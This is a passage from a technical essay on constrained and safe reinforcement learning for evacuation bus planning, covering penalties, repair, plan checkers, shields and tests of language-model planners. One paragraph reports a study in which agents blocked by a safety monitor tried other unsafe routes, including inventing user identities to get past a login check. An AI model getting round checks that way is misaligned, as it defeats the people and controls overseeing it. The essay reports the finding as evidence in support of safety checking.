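A larger deduction also leaves more people behind. Suppose 100 buses are in this position, each with a 2% risk of returning late if it adds the stop. With no additional deduction, all of them add it. They collect 500 more people, and on average two buses with 50 people each return late. With a deduction of 450, no bus adds the stop, so none returns late but the 500 people are left behind. Which outcome is better depends on how dangerous a late return is and whether the people left behind have cars. The authority should make that judgement, but a programmer makes it implicitly by choosing the deduction.

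The calculation shows what the reward encourages, but a trained policy may be more or less cautious than that. In Lischka and Kulcsár's 100 test problems with uncertain travel times, the policy trained with the zero reward never brought the bus back late. Those travel times seldom differed from the estimates by more than 10%, so the test provides little evidence of how the policy would perform on a day with severe congestion.

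### Finding the right weight

When travel times are certain, a large enough penalty selects the right plan. In the worked example, any deduction above 0.21 people per minute of lateness makes the 57-minute plan score higher than every late plan. But developers often penalize the whole limited quantity, in this case every minute of driving, instead of only the minutes over the limit.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue against this practice for non-negotiable requirements. One of their reasons is that sometimes no weight gives the right answer. Suppose the bus had 68 minutes instead of 60. The best plan would then take all 68 minutes, fetching B and D together and then C, for a total of 16 people. If the penalty for each minute of driving is less than about 0.19 people, the 84-minute plan scores higher. If the penalty is larger, the 57-minute plan or an even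 shorter one scores higher. No weight gives the 68-minute plan the highest score. Penalizing only the minutes after the deadline avoids this problem, and Ramirez and colleagues exempt such penalties from their criticism.

Even when a suitable weight exists, finding it can take many attempts. In an example that Ramirez and colleagues reproduce, the developers of an image classifier needed seven complete training runs to find a weight that set at least half of the network's parameters to zero without overshooting that target. For a planner that trains for eight hours, seven runs would take more than two days. Ramirez and colleagues also point out that a developer can relax a requirement by lowering its weight, in a change that looks like routine tuning. A stated limit of 60 minutes is easier to check, and anyone can see when it changes.

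Lagrangian training adjusts the weight automatically. After each round, the program compares the measured average cost $\bar c$ with the budget and sets

$$w \leftarrow \max\{0,\; w + \alpha(\bar c - b)\} ,$$

where $\alpha$ controls the size of the adjustment. Suppose the authority accepts late returns in 1% of cases, the policy is currently late in 6%, and $\alpha$ is 1,000. The weight then rises by 50, which for the bus with 45 people aboard lowers the acceptable risk from 10% to 5%. If the policy is late less often than the budget allows, the weight falls again. With a budget of zero it can only rise or stay the same.

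This method targets the stated limit directly, and in Ramirez and colleagues' tests it was much easier to tune than a fixed penalty. But a limit that holds on the training problems may not hold on new ones, and a rising penalty weight can make the policy stop performing its task. Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds of stricter constraint in the robot navigation tests. The reward fell almost to zero, and the worst tenth of runs still reached more than five times the limit. In simulated running tasks with a speed limit, similar measures worked without ruining performance. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the difference depends on how reliably a policy can produce runs that are both safe and useful. Bus evacuation with optional stops is probably one of the easier cases, because a bus can usually make short trips with time to spare.

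### How these methods perform on operations problems

Most tests of safe reinforcement learning involve robots. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) provides nine simulated tasks that resemble evacuation planning more closely, because they combine yes-or-no decisions with limits on stock, equipment and time. The tasks include running power stations, scheduling maintenance and dividing a chemical plant's equipment among production steps, but none involves routing vehicles.

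Ramanujam and colleagues tested eight training methods, most of which adjust a penalty during training or limit how far the policy may change in one update. They counted a result as feasible if the average violation cost over ten runs stayed below 25, so a "feasible" policy could still break constraints. The most successful method met this standard in five environments, and two methods met it in one each. For versions of the environments without randomness, exact solvers found the best solution while enforcing every constraint.

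The methods did best on inventory, maintenance and electricity tasks, and badly on blending liquids and scheduling production in the chemical plant. Ramanujam and colleagues attribute this partly to abrupt changes in feasibility, where a slightly different action changes the sequence of tasks or uses up material that a later step needs. Training works through small adjustments, so it has trouble with such jumps. Bus routes have them too, since one more stop can make a plan with three spare minutes run late.

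These results suggest using a penalty to train the policy to favour plans within the limit, and relying on something else to enforce the limit.

### Repairing a finished plan

If every stop is optional, even a simple repair program can guarantee a feasible plan. Suppose the planner for the 10-seat bus produces the 68-minute plan with B, D and C, which exceeds the 60-minute limit. Removing D leaves S-B-S-C-S, which brings 11 people in 54 minutes. The program can then insert A before B to get S-A-B-S-C-S, the best plan. Removing stops eventually produces a feasible plan because it never makes a route longer, and a bus that stays at the shelter breaks no limit. But the repaired plan may not be the best one. The program might remove C instead of D and stop there, which would bring only 10 people.

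This solution doesn't work when stops are compulsory, because the program can only reorder them. In the earlier version of the example with 20 seats and 65 minutes, the route S-B-D-A-C-S collects everyone but takes 71 minutes. Moving A to the front gives S-A-B-D-C-S, which takes 61 minutes. With many stops and a time window for each, a useful change is harder to find, because visiting one stop earlier can make several others late.

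Construct-and-Refine, the 2026 method that Bi and colleagues also tested on delivery routes, learns which changes to make. It first builds several different routes for each training problem. The construction policy cannot visit a stop twice, but it can miss time windows. In the stronger of two versions, a learned mask that predicts dead ends also guides the choice of stops.

The program then scores each route on its length, total lateness and number of late stops, and keeps the routes with the lowest scores. A second part of the neural network changes each of these routes five times. In the time-window tests, each change cuts up to four links in the route and reconnects the pieces in another order. The network chooses the cuts using the arrival time and lateness at each stop and a record of whether the last three versions of the route were feasible.

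A change may temporarily make a route worse. In one test, a route became feasible after the first change, was infeasible after each of the next eleven, and was feasible again and shorter after the thirteenth. The program saves the best route found so far, so temporarily worse versions don't make the final route worse.

The construction and repair parts of the network train together and share the layers that process the map and the time windows. The construction part receives the usual reward for routes that are better than average and a small bonus for variety. If the repair part improves a route, the construction part also learns to imitate the improved version. The repair part receives a reward for each improvement. In use, the planner creates eight versions of each problem by rotating and mirroring the map, builds a route for each, applies 5 to 20 changes and outputs the best feasible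 result.

### Results with strict time windows

Bi and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 problems in which one vehicle must visit every stop within that stop's time window. Every problem had a feasible route. The comparison included LKH-3, a conventional solver that repeatedly rearranges a route but does not prove that the result is the best possible. The times in the table are for all 10,000 problems.

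| Method | Infeasible, 50 stops | Time | Infeasible, 100 stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties alone | 37.27% | 4 s | 38.22% | 14 s |
| Penalties and learned mask | 2.67% | 7 s | 6.96% | 32 s |
| The same with 5 repair steps | 0.02% | 17 s | 0.10% | 58 s |
| The same with 10 repair steps | 0.01% | 29 s | 0.03% | 1.4 min |
| The same with 20 repair steps | 0.00% | 52 s | 0.02% | 2.4 min |
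| LKH-3, 100 trials | 11.88% | 7 min | 31.05% | 27 min |
| LKH-3, 10,000 trials | 0.12% | 7 h | 0.13% | 1.4 days |

Penalties alone left more than a third of the routes infeasible. The learned mask removed most of these failures, and repair removed nearly all the rest. With 100 stops, the method needed both the mask and repair, since 2.34% of the routes built without the mask were still infeasible after 20 repair steps. On average, the repaired routes were 0.005% longer than those of LKH-3 with 50 stops and 0.146% longer with 100.

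The learned planner's speed advantage is smaller than the running times suggest. It solved many problems at once on a graphics processor, and LKH-3's 1.4 days come to only about 12 seconds per problem.

Repair works better from some starting routes than from others. When Bi and colleagues combined a previously trained construction policy with a separately trained repair policy on problems with 50 stops, 2.59% of the plans were infeasible, hardly fewer than without repair. Training the two policies together reduced this to 0.00% if they shared part of the network, but still left about 2% infeasible if their networks were separate. A repair policy that started from random routes and had only 20 steps found no feasible plans.

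The results also depend on how closely the training problems resemble the real ones. In a further test with 100 stops, Bi and colleagues trained planners on loose time windows and tested them on tight ones. The planner with the learned mask but no repair produced infeasible plans in 31.37% of cases. With repair, the rate was 3.52%, below the 4.62% of a masked planner trained on tight windows. An emergency could easily bring tighter limits than the training data, in which case the near-zero rates in the table are probably too optimistic.

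### A learned plan as a solver's starting point

A conventional solver can also improve a learned plan. An exact solver such as Gurobi divides the problem into cases, for example plans in which a bus drives directly from A to B and plans in which it does not. For each case, it calculates an upper bound on the number of people that any plan in that case could transport. If the bound is no higher than the number in the best plan found so far, the solver can discard the case. Starting from a good learned plan gives the solver something to improve and lets it discard many cases early. The solver enforces every constraint in the written model, so its result is feasible under the same estimates.

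This probably explains why, in Lischka and Kulcsár's San Francisco example with 100 pickup points, the solver did better in ten minutes starting from the learned plan than in 24 hours starting from scratch. It improved on the learned plan by adding one more pickup point.

The benefit was smaller with 20 points. Lischka and Kulcsár gave the solver one minute and started it from either the greedy plan or the learned one. In four of the 16 settings, both starts led to a plan that brought everyone. In the other 12, the learned start gave a higher average quota in ten and a lower one in two, and its advantage was never more than 1.4 percentage points. In five settings, one minute with the learned start gave a better result than half an hour with the greedy start.

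Bi and colleagues found a larger effect on feasibility when they used LKH-3 to improve routes with 50 stops. With the same limited time, 60.66% of the results were infeasible when LKH-3 started from random routes, compared with 0.20% when it started from a learned planner's routes.

If an exact mask controlled the construction, this combination gives an authority a feasible plan after a second, and the solver can use the remaining time before departure to improve it. If someone stops the solver early, the authority still has the best plan found so far.

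### Projection and whole vehicles

Some evacuation decisions are quantities rather than routes, such as the share of traffic to send along each road. If a policy proposes shares that break a limit, a program can replace them with the closest shares that do not. This correction is called projection. For a proposal $\hat x$ and a set $F$ of feasible decisions, it calculates

$$x^{*} = \arg\min_{x \in F} \lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 .$$

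Suppose a policy assigns 70% of the cars to the first of three roads, 20% to the second and 10% to the third, but the first road can take only 50%. Projection reduces the first road's share to 50% and divides the excess equally between the other two, which then get 30% and 20%. Kushwaha and colleagues describe a similar technique for robots, in which a safety layer corrects each command before it reaches the motors.

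Projection is quick and exact when the limits are simple and the quantities can take any value. But it finds the closest feasible decision, which may not be the best one. If the third road is much slower than the second, dividing the excess equally between them is a poor choice. Projecting one decision also does not ensure that a feasible decision will exist at the next step.

The shares may not correspond to whole vehicles, which hardly matters for a few thousand cars but can matter a great deal for buses. Suppose five buses with 10 seats each have time for one trip, and 25, 15 and 10 people are waiting in three districts. Projected shares of 50%, 30% and 20% provide exactly enough seats, but only if the plan can send 2.5, 1.5 and 1 buses. Rounding up requires six buses, one more than there are. Rounding down, or dividing the five whole buses in any other way, leaves some people without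 seats.

A similar jump occurs in the chemical plant that Ramanujam and colleagues study. Each production step has a minimum batch size, and if there is too little material to reach it, the correction program reduces the batch to zero. Ramanujam and colleagues conclude that neither penalties nor projection after the decision can guarantee feasibility in such problems. An evacuation planner that works with fractions must therefore check seats and times again after rounding to whole vehicles.

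## Checking a plan or a step with a separate program

A mistake in a planner's code or data can make both its mask and its repair program fail, so an authority has good reason to test the planner's output with separate software. A plan checker tests a finished plan against written constraints and accepts or rejects it. A shield tests the safety of each step the policy proposes during the operation and replaces any that fail.

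### Recomputing a plan

The checker needs the plan, the written constraints and current data, such as driving times and the number of people at each point. It ignores any totals the planner reports. It follows each bus from stop to stop, recomputes the load and the time, and compares them with the limits. It halts at the first value that breaks a limit and outputs the value, the limit and the stop where it happened.

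Suppose a faulty planner proposes S-B-D-S-C-S for the 10-seat bus in the worked example, which would bring 16 people.

| Stop | Minute | People aboard when leaving | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0 | 0 | pass |
| B | 15 | 5 | pass |
| D | 24 | 10 | pass |
| S | 44 | 0 | pass |
| C | 56 | 6 | pass |
| S | 68 | – | reject: return at minute 68, limit 60 |

A plan that began S-C-B would fail at the second pickup because there would be 11 people for 10 seats. The checker accepts S-A-B-S-C-S because it passes at every stop.

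A programmer might forget some tests because they are so obvious. For example, the plan S-C-S-C-S takes 48 minutes and never overloads the bus. It appears to bring 12 people, but only 6 are waiting at C, so the checker also has to test that no point appears twice.

Researchers in automated planning have long used separate programs to check plans. One of these, VAL, dates from 2004. Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025) used it in *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* to test plans written by language models. A plan passes if the conditions for each action hold when that action is taken and the last action reaches the goal.

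### Why checking is faster than planning

For a plan with 100 pickups, the checker looks up a few hundred numbers and does a few hundred additions and comparisons. Planning is hard because there are so many possible plans, but the checker checks only one.

The definition of NP describes the same difference. Finding out whether any plan brings at least 15 people within the hour may take a long search. But once someone has found S-A-B-S-C-S, a few additions prove that the answer is yes. For problems of this kind, nobody knows a general way to give a comparably short proof that no plan reaches a given number, such as 16.

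A checker can therefore confirm that a plan is feasible under the current data and brings 15 people, but not that it is the best plan. It would also accept S-A-S, which brings four. An authority can guard against poor plans by adding a minimum to the written constraints, such as the 10 people the greedy rule brings.

### Separate code and separate data

A checker misses any error it shares with the planner. Lischka and Kulcsár's definition of the allowed steps, for example, omits pickup deadlines. If the people at C will wait only 40 minutes, a checker that reuses this definition accepts a bus that arrives at minute 45. A checker written from the authority's list of constraints rejects it.

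The same applies to data preparation. Suppose a script converts road lengths into driving times and uses the wrong speed for one class of road. If both programs read its output, both will calculate 57 minutes for a plan that takes 65. The checker should therefore read the original data with its own code, preferably written by different people.

Simulated data need the same separation, as Dev, Basak and colleagues (2026) found in *When Local Guarantees Do Not Compose*. Their software combines three existing travel planners to plan trips that must stay within budget with a probability of at least 90%. To estimate this probability, the program simulates 2,000 sets of prices. The first version used the same 2,000 sets to choose each plan and to check it. Every plan passed, but when a separate program simulated 100,000 new sets, 22% of the plans failed.

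Selection caused the failures, because a program that searches for the best plan that just meets a limit on a sample tends to find plans that were lucky on that sample. In the independent test, 81% of the plans within 0.5% of the budget failed, but none with more than 2% to spare did. When Dev and colleagues tested each plan on 2,000 fresh sets of prices before releasing it, the failures disappeared, and just as many requests received a plan. A bus planner that picks the fullest plan that is on time in 90% of simulated traffic conditions would have the same problem, so its checker needs separate simulations.

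### Shields: testing each step in operation

A shield has four parts. The first two are a model of the system, which gives the possible situations and what each step can lead to, and a set of unsafe states, such as any bus still out after minute 60. The other two are a test for each proposed step and a rule for choosing a substitute.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) describes the classical shield, which allows a step only if the system can still avoid every unsafe state with certainty. With fixed driving times, this is the same return-trip test that the action mask uses. If the policy proposes D at minute 33, the shield sends the bus to C or keeps it at S, because the bus could not get back from D before minute 73. Unlike a mask, which removes D before the policy chooses, this kind of shield replaces the choice afterwards. The classical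 shield keeps the system safe whatever the policy proposes and never interferes with a policy that was already safe.

Under uncertain traffic, though, almost every drive has some tiny chance of ending in a late return, and a classical shield would keep the bus at the shelter all day. Probabilistic shields accept a small risk instead. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the following condition. Let $P_h(s,a)$ be the probability of staying safe for the next $h$ steps if the bus takes step $a$ in situation $s$ and then behaves as safely as possible. With a risk limit $\theta$, the shield allows step $a$ if

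$$P_h(s,a) \ge 1-\theta .$$

If no step passes, the shield allows only those whose probability is within a small margin of the safest one.

At minute 33, the bus has 27 minutes left for the 24-minute trip to C and back. Suppose 4% of such trips take longer than 27 minutes. A shield with a 5% risk limit allows the trip, but one with a 2% limit keeps the bus at the shelter. Suppose instead that at minute 47 a bus is stuck in traffic, still 20 minutes from the shelter. No step is likely to get it back in time, so the shield picks the least bad one, probably the direct drive. The risk limit no longer holds, and Brorholt and colleagues acknowledge that a bus under such a shield can end up in this situation.

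### Risk adds up over a mission

The condition above looks only at the risk ahead and ignores the risks the bus has already taken. Suppose a mission has twelve steps, and each has a 1% chance of failure if all the earlier ones went well. A shield with a limit of 1% allows every step, but the probability that at least one fails is

$$1 - 0.99^{12} \approx 11.4\% .$$

With 30 such steps it would be 26%. In an example from Heck and colleagues, the mission limit is 10%, but a common type of per-step shield allows two risky steps in a row. A policy that takes both fails in 27.1% of cases.

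One solution is to divide the mission's risk among the steps. In Goodall and Belardinelli's *RECREG* (2026), a second policy, trained only for safety, stands ready as a backup. Step number $t$ passes only if the risk of taking it and then following the backup policy is below a budget $\varepsilon_t$. If the step fails the test, the backup policy chooses instead. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the risk of the whole mission is at most $\varepsilon$ if the backup policy meets that limit at the start and

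$$\sum_t \varepsilon_t \le \varepsilon .$$

At the start, the bus can stay at the shelter with no risk of a late return. Each approved step begins a stretch that lasts until the next approved step, and the backup policy makes any further choices during that stretch. The risk of failing in the stretch is below the step's budget $\varepsilon_t$, so the risk of failing at any point in the mission is below the sum of the budgets.

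Equal budgets are simple but usually too strict, as Goodall and Belardinelli note. If the five steps of S-A-B-S-C-S split a mission risk limit of 5% equally, each may use 1%. The shield then blocks the trip to C, which has a 4% risk, even though the first three steps used almost none of their budgets. As a result, the bus brings 9 people instead of 15. The shield would allow the trip if it carried unused budget forward.

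In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) give the policy its remaining risk budget as an input. At each step, the policy also chooses a budget for each situation that could follow, and the average of these budgets, weighted by probability, may not exceed the current one. Suppose a bus has 2% left, and the next road has an 80% chance of being clear and a 20% chance of being jammed. The policy could allow 1% for the clear road and 6% for the jam, because 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 6% = 2%. They prove that every policy trained this way stays within the mission limit, and that the best of them performs almost as well as the best safe policy. But the extra choices make training harder, and Goodall and Belardinelli's simpler method earned higher rewards in four test environments.

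Heck and colleagues prove that for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 100%, there are problems in which no shield can both enforce the limit and leave alone every policy that meets it. Their example uses a limit of 50%, which is unrealistically high but keeps the arithmetic simple. In an evacuation version of the example, a fire is equally likely to spread north or south, and in either case the bus can take a safe road or a road on which it is certain to fail. One policy takes the fatal road only if the fire goes north, and another only if it goes south. Each fails half the time, which the limit allows. But a shield that leaves both policies alone has to allow the fatal road in both cases, so it also allows a third policy that always takes the fatal road and always fails.

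When the fire goes north, the first and third policies propose the same step, so the shield can't distinguish them. If it blocks the step, it interferes with a policy that is within the limit. If it allows the step, it must block the fatal road in the south, which interferes with the second policy. A designer therefore has to give up some safety or some freedom, and should give up freedom in an evacuation.

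Heck and colleagues also build shields that start strict and gradually permit more, adding a choice from past missions only if the mission limit still holds. The shield may change only between missions, because if it is updated after every step, the combined result can exceed the limit even though each version is safe by itself.

### What the guarantees take for granted

The results of Heck and colleagues and of the 2025 risk-budget method require a model with known probabilities. So does the version of *RECREG* that guarantees safety from the start of training. For an evacuation, the model would need the probability of every delay on every road, which nobody knows.

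Brorholt and colleagues assume less. They take as known which states each step can lead to, and estimate the probabilities as ranges during training. Suppose the risk of a step lies between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A cautious shield uses the upper figure and blocks the step, while an optimistic one uses the lower figure and allows it. More data narrow the range, but a very cautious shield can prevent the training runs that would supply them. The method also assumes that the probabilities stay the same, which is doubtful when a fire is spreading.

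*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) proves that every policy the shield allows meets the mission limit if the true probabilities lie within such ranges. The method ensures that they do with a confidence chosen in advance. In the paper's experiments, a shield built from single best estimates could fail to enforce the limit.

These guarantees need a lot of data. For the version of *RECREG* that learns its model, Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the number of times the program must try each step in each situation grows with $(H/\varepsilon')^2$, where $H$ is the number of steps the shield looks ahead and $\varepsilon'$ is the permitted error. With twelve steps and an error of 1%, this factor alone is 1.44 million. No city has evacuated often enough to provide that much data, so it would have to come from a simulator, and the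 guarantee would then apply to the simulator rather than to a real evacuation.

Other methods need no explicit model, but their guarantees are weaker. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) limits only the average cost, and its bound depends on how accurately a neural network has learned to estimate future costs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) trains a program to estimate whether a whole sequence of steps will end safely. For a bus, the sequence could be a complete round trip instead of the drive to the next stop. In simulated city navigation, training was considerably safer than with a shield that tested single steps, but a learned estimate can be wrong.

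### After a rejection

A checker that rejects every plan never approves an infeasible one, but it is useless in an emergency because no one gets out. The software therefore has to do something after a rejection.

One option after a rejection is to ask the planner for another plan, which takes about a second with a learned planner. Another is to repair the rejected plan, which can turn the 68-minute plan into S-A-B-S-C-S. The checker has to check the repaired plan too, because the repair program may have errors. If no plan passes by a set time, the authority uses a simple fallback plan prepared in advance. In the example, that could be S-A-B-S, which brings 9 people in 33 minutes, with 27 minutes to spare. The fallback plan also needs a check against current data, preferably before the planner starts, so that an accepted plan is available from the beginning.

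Submitting another plan after a rejection is harmless if the check is exact, but it weakens a statistical check. Dev and colleagues use a test that has at most a 5% chance of passing a plan that is too risky. If a planner submits 20 such plans and each is tested with a fresh simulation, the chance that at least one passes can reach 64%. Dev and colleagues point out that their guarantee applies to each plan tested, not to the plan the program finally releases after others have failed. A stricter threshold or a limit on the number of attempts reduces the problem.

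When a plan fails, the program moves to a cheaper one rather than trying another at random. Without the final check, it would have released 352 plans that failed the independent simulation. Instead, it replaced 351 of them with acceptable plans and withheld the other. If no plan exists, the program searches for the smallest change to the budget, trip length or month that would make one possible. A bus planner asked to bring all 20 people with one bus in an hour could similarly report that the trip would need 24 more minutes or a second bus.

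*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies of software agents based on language models and found that most systems respond to a violation only by blocking the action or aborting the task. In one study of customer-service tasks, a monitor stopped up to 94% of the unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents still finished fewer than 5% of tasks without an error or a violation. The agents tried other unsafe ways to finish, such as inventing user identities to get past a login check. Because this is a single study of a different kind of task, the result is weak evidence about buses. But it is a good reason to measure how many people the accepted plans bring to safety, as well as how many violations the checker stops.

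Replacing a bad action can work much better than blocking it. Agent-C, a system by Dantas and colleagues, makes the language model generate a permitted action whenever it is about to take a forbidden one. With GPT-5, compliance rose from 83.7% to 100%, and task completion rose from 66.1% to 70.6%.

### Plans written by language models

An official can describe a problem to a language model in plain language, including a constraint that no programmer foresaw. The model may produce a plan that looks sensible, but an ordinary language model has no action mask to block steps that violate limits on seats or driving times.

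In May 2026, Chen, Yin and colleagues published *DisasterBench*, a test with 233 disaster-response planning tasks. Each plan is a sequence of up to nine analysis programs, such as one that forecasts rain and another that predicts flood depth from the forecast. A plan counts as correct only if every program, input and connection matches the reference solution. Chen and colleagues tested 14 models with five prompting methods. Some of the models' best results follow.

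| Model | Correct plans |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 73.39% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 66.52% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 66.52% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.67% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62.66% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.80% |
| Ministral-3B | 36.91% |

Longer plans failed more often. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was almost perfect on one-step tasks but got only 53% to 61% of four-step tasks right. Chen and colleagues also recorded the first error in each failed plan, which separates the original mistake from the errors it causes. With four of the five prompting methods, the first error was most often the choice of a similar but unsuitable program. *DisasterBench* doesn't test routes or vehicle limits, so it measures only part of what an evacuation planner must do.

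Huang and colleagues tested constraints directly, in a study first posted in October 2025 and later revised. They added one sentence to each problem in two standard planning puzzles, stacking blocks and finding a coin in a house. One such sentence requires the yellow block to move immediately after every move of the red block. The models were Gemini-3-Flash, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-32B. The added sentence often halved the share of correct plans, and it cut the share by around 30% even for Gemini-3-Flash, the strongest model. Newer models would probably do better on both tests, but a plan checker takes so little computing to run that there is no reason to leave it out.

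A language model can also translate the problem into a formal language and leave the planning to a solver. The solver obeys the constraints exactly as the model wrote them, which may not be what the official meant. Dantas and colleagues report a test in which 96.1% of GPT-4o's translations followed the rules of the formal language, but only 24.8% had the right meaning. The best specially trained model got the meaning right in 34.2% of its translations.

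A wrong translation is especially dangerous in the checker. Suppose the official writes that buses must finish by minute 60, and the model translates this as "the last pickup must happen by minute 60." The 68-minute plan reaches C at minute 56, so the checker accepts it. For standing limits such as seats and return times, experts should write the formal constraints in advance and test them on plans that ought to fail.

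Using a second language model as the checker is easier but less reliable. In one study that Dantas and colleagues cite, a language model checking household robots' plans found at most 90% of the errors. An ordinary program can add up minutes and passengers without a language model.

A strict check also can't make up for a weak planner. Dev and colleagues gave their three travel planners to leading language models as tools, along with a program that rechecked each plan on the model's own price simulations. Between 15% and 30% of the plans still exceeded the budget. Checking the plans on fresh simulations removed the overruns, but then only 32% to 41% of the requests that had a valid plan received one.

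### Plans that pass separately and fail together

Suppose a shelter has 40 places left, and two buses are on their way with 25 people each. A checker that tests each bus separately compares 25 with 40 and accepts both plans. Its arithmetic is right and each plan is correct by itself, but together the buses bring 50 people, and ten of them have nowhere to stay.

Dev and colleagues measured how often this happens in travel planning. Their itinerary planner and budget planner each obey their own constraints, but both spend the traveller's money. When the planners ran one after another, the combined plan broke a shared limit in 20.7% of the requests that had a budget and a feasible plan. At the smallest workable budget, 67% of the plans broke a limit, but only 4.5% did with 25% more money.

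Dividing the resource in advance keeps the total within the limit, but it also rules out some plans that would work. If each of two buses gets 20 of the 40 places, the total can never exceed 40, but one bus can't bring 30 people and the other 10, although everyone would fit. Fixed shares of the budget also worked badly in the travel tests.

Uncertain numbers make the division harder. Suppose the number of people on each of the two buses follows a bell-shaped distribution, averaging 17 and exceeding 21 in one case out of ten. Adding the two high figures gives 42, which is over the shelter's limit of 40. But if the numbers are independent, both buses will seldom be unusually full at once, and the total will exceed 40 in only about 9% of cases. If the same evacuation order fills both buses, their numbers rise together and the risk is about 17%.

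A checker that adds up separate safety margins is often too strict, and one that treats related numbers as independent is too lenient. Dev and colleagues found that only 30% of requests received a plan with separate margins, compared with 60% when the program calculated the risk for the total. When the program treated the prices as independent, 92% of the plans it released were too likely to exceed the budget.

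Planning everything together avoids the conflict but takes more computation. Dev and colleagues' program first estimates whether the plans risk exceeding the limit on a shared resource, then jointly plans only the parts that use that resource. It found a plan wherever an exhaustive search of the same options did, with about half as many calls to the individual planners as planning everything together. In an evacuation, buses bound for different shelters could keep their separate plans, while those bound for a nearly full shelter would need a joint one. The checker should also reserve places when it accepts a plan. Otherwise, it could accept plans for two buses in the same minute that both use the same 40 places.

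### When the map is wrong

A checker that works from a wrong road map can approve an impossible plan. Suppose the bridge between A and B has collapsed, so the trip between them takes 28 minutes by detour instead of 8. The map still shows the bridge, so the checker calculates 57 minutes for S-A-B-S-C-S and accepts it, although the plan now takes 77. Writing the checker's code separately from the planner's doesn't prevent this error if both programs use the same outdated map.

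Wrong probabilities have the same effect on statistical checks. Dev and colleagues' final version released no plan that failed the independent simulation, but that simulation used the same price model. When they let prices vary 25% more widely than the model assumed, only 0.7% of the plans still met the required probability of staying within budget.

A shield has one advantage here because it can use the actual time. After the detour, the bus reaches B at minute 38 and the shelter at minute 53. The shield calculates that a trip to C would last until minute 77 and keeps the bus at S, with 9 people safe. But if the unreported closure is instead on the road from C back to the shelter, the shield allows the trip to C at minute 33. When the bus reaches the closure, the shield may have no safe step left to substitute.

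## Why a valid plan fails on the road, and what spare time buys

Masks, repair programs and plan checkers test a plan against estimates. They can guarantee that S-A-B-S-C-S meets the 60-minute limit if every drive takes as long as expected, every road is open and the expected number of people is waiting at each point. In an emergency any of these assumptions can fail, and the bus may then return late even if the driver follows the plan.

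### How the estimates go wrong

A driving time calculated from road length and speed limit does not account for traffic, smoke or fallen power lines, which slow a bus down. With one minute of boarding at each pickup, the 57-minute plan has no spare time left. If the drives are as likely to run slow as fast, the bus has a 50% chance of being late.

Roads can also close. *Dynamic Network Flow Optimization for Real-time Evacuation Reroute Planning* (Darvishan and Lim, 2021) lists flooding, wildfire, accidents, debris, sinkholes and collapsed highway structures among the causes. An earlier rerouting model allowed for only one blocked road, which Darvishan and Lim consider unrealistic because several roads can fail at different times.

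More or fewer people than expected may be waiting at a stop. In the uncertain version of their model, Lischka and Kulcsár assume that there can only be fewer, because some people give up waiting and drive. The bus loses time if it goes to an empty stop. Extra people may not fit on the bus. The trip to A and B fills 9 of the 10 seats, so if two more people turn up at B, one of them has to stay behind.

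This estimate failed for the whole town of Paradise, California. The Camp Fire of November 2018 killed 85 people and destroyed more than 18,000 buildings in and around the town. In *A Case Study of the Camp Fire*, Maranghides, Link and colleagues (2023) reconstructed the evacuation for NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, from more than 2,600 observations. The town's plan was to evacuate a few zones at a time. Officials feared "breaking the system" if everyone left at once, but the fire spread so fast that by 08:03 they had ordered everyone out. The main roads then gridlocked.

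### The chance of a late return

Lischka and Kulcsár model driving times with a normal distribution in which 95% of values lie within 10% of the estimate. Since 95% of values in a normal distribution lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the average, the standard deviation of a drive is 10% of the estimated time divided by 1.96, or about 5.1% of the estimate.

The five drives of S-A-B-S-C-S take 10, 8, 15, 12 and 12 minutes. If their delays are independent, a slow drive says nothing about the next one, and slow and fast drives partly cancel out. The standard deviation of the total is then

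$$\sigma_{\text{ind}} = 0.051\,\sqrt{10^2+8^2+15^2+12^2+12^2} \approx 1.33 \text{ minutes.}$$

The 3 spare minutes equal 2.26 standard deviations, and the chance of exceeding them is about 1.2%.

If all drives slow down together by the same percentage, nothing cancels out:

$$\sigma_{\text{shared}} = 0.051\,(10+8+15+12+12) \approx 2.91 \text{ minutes.}$$

Each drive is as uncertain as before, but the same 3 minutes now equal only 1.03 standard deviations, so the chance of a late return is about 15%.

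Real delays lie somewhere between these two cases. If every pair of drives has the correlation $\rho$, which is 0 for independent delays and 1 for fully shared ones, the variance of the total is

$$\sigma^2 = (1-\rho)\,\sigma_{\text{ind}}^2 + \rho\,\sigma_{\text{shared}}^2 .$$

With a correlation of 0.5, the chance of a late return is already 9%.

Shared delays can also make a whole fleet late at once. Suppose ten buses each have a 57-minute plan like this one. If all delays are independent, the chance that at least one bus is late is 11%, and if one is, the other nine will probably be on time and may be able to help. If one slowdown affects the whole town, there is a 15% chance that all ten are late.

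### Why delays in a disaster are mostly shared

Delays on different stretches of road are linked even in everyday traffic. *Predicting Stochastic Travel Times based on High-Volume Floating Car Data* (2018) simulated trips using speeds recorded by cars on the road. When the simulation drew the speed on each stretch independently, the variations cancelled out and every trip took close to the average time. Trip times varied much more when the simulation did not assume independence.

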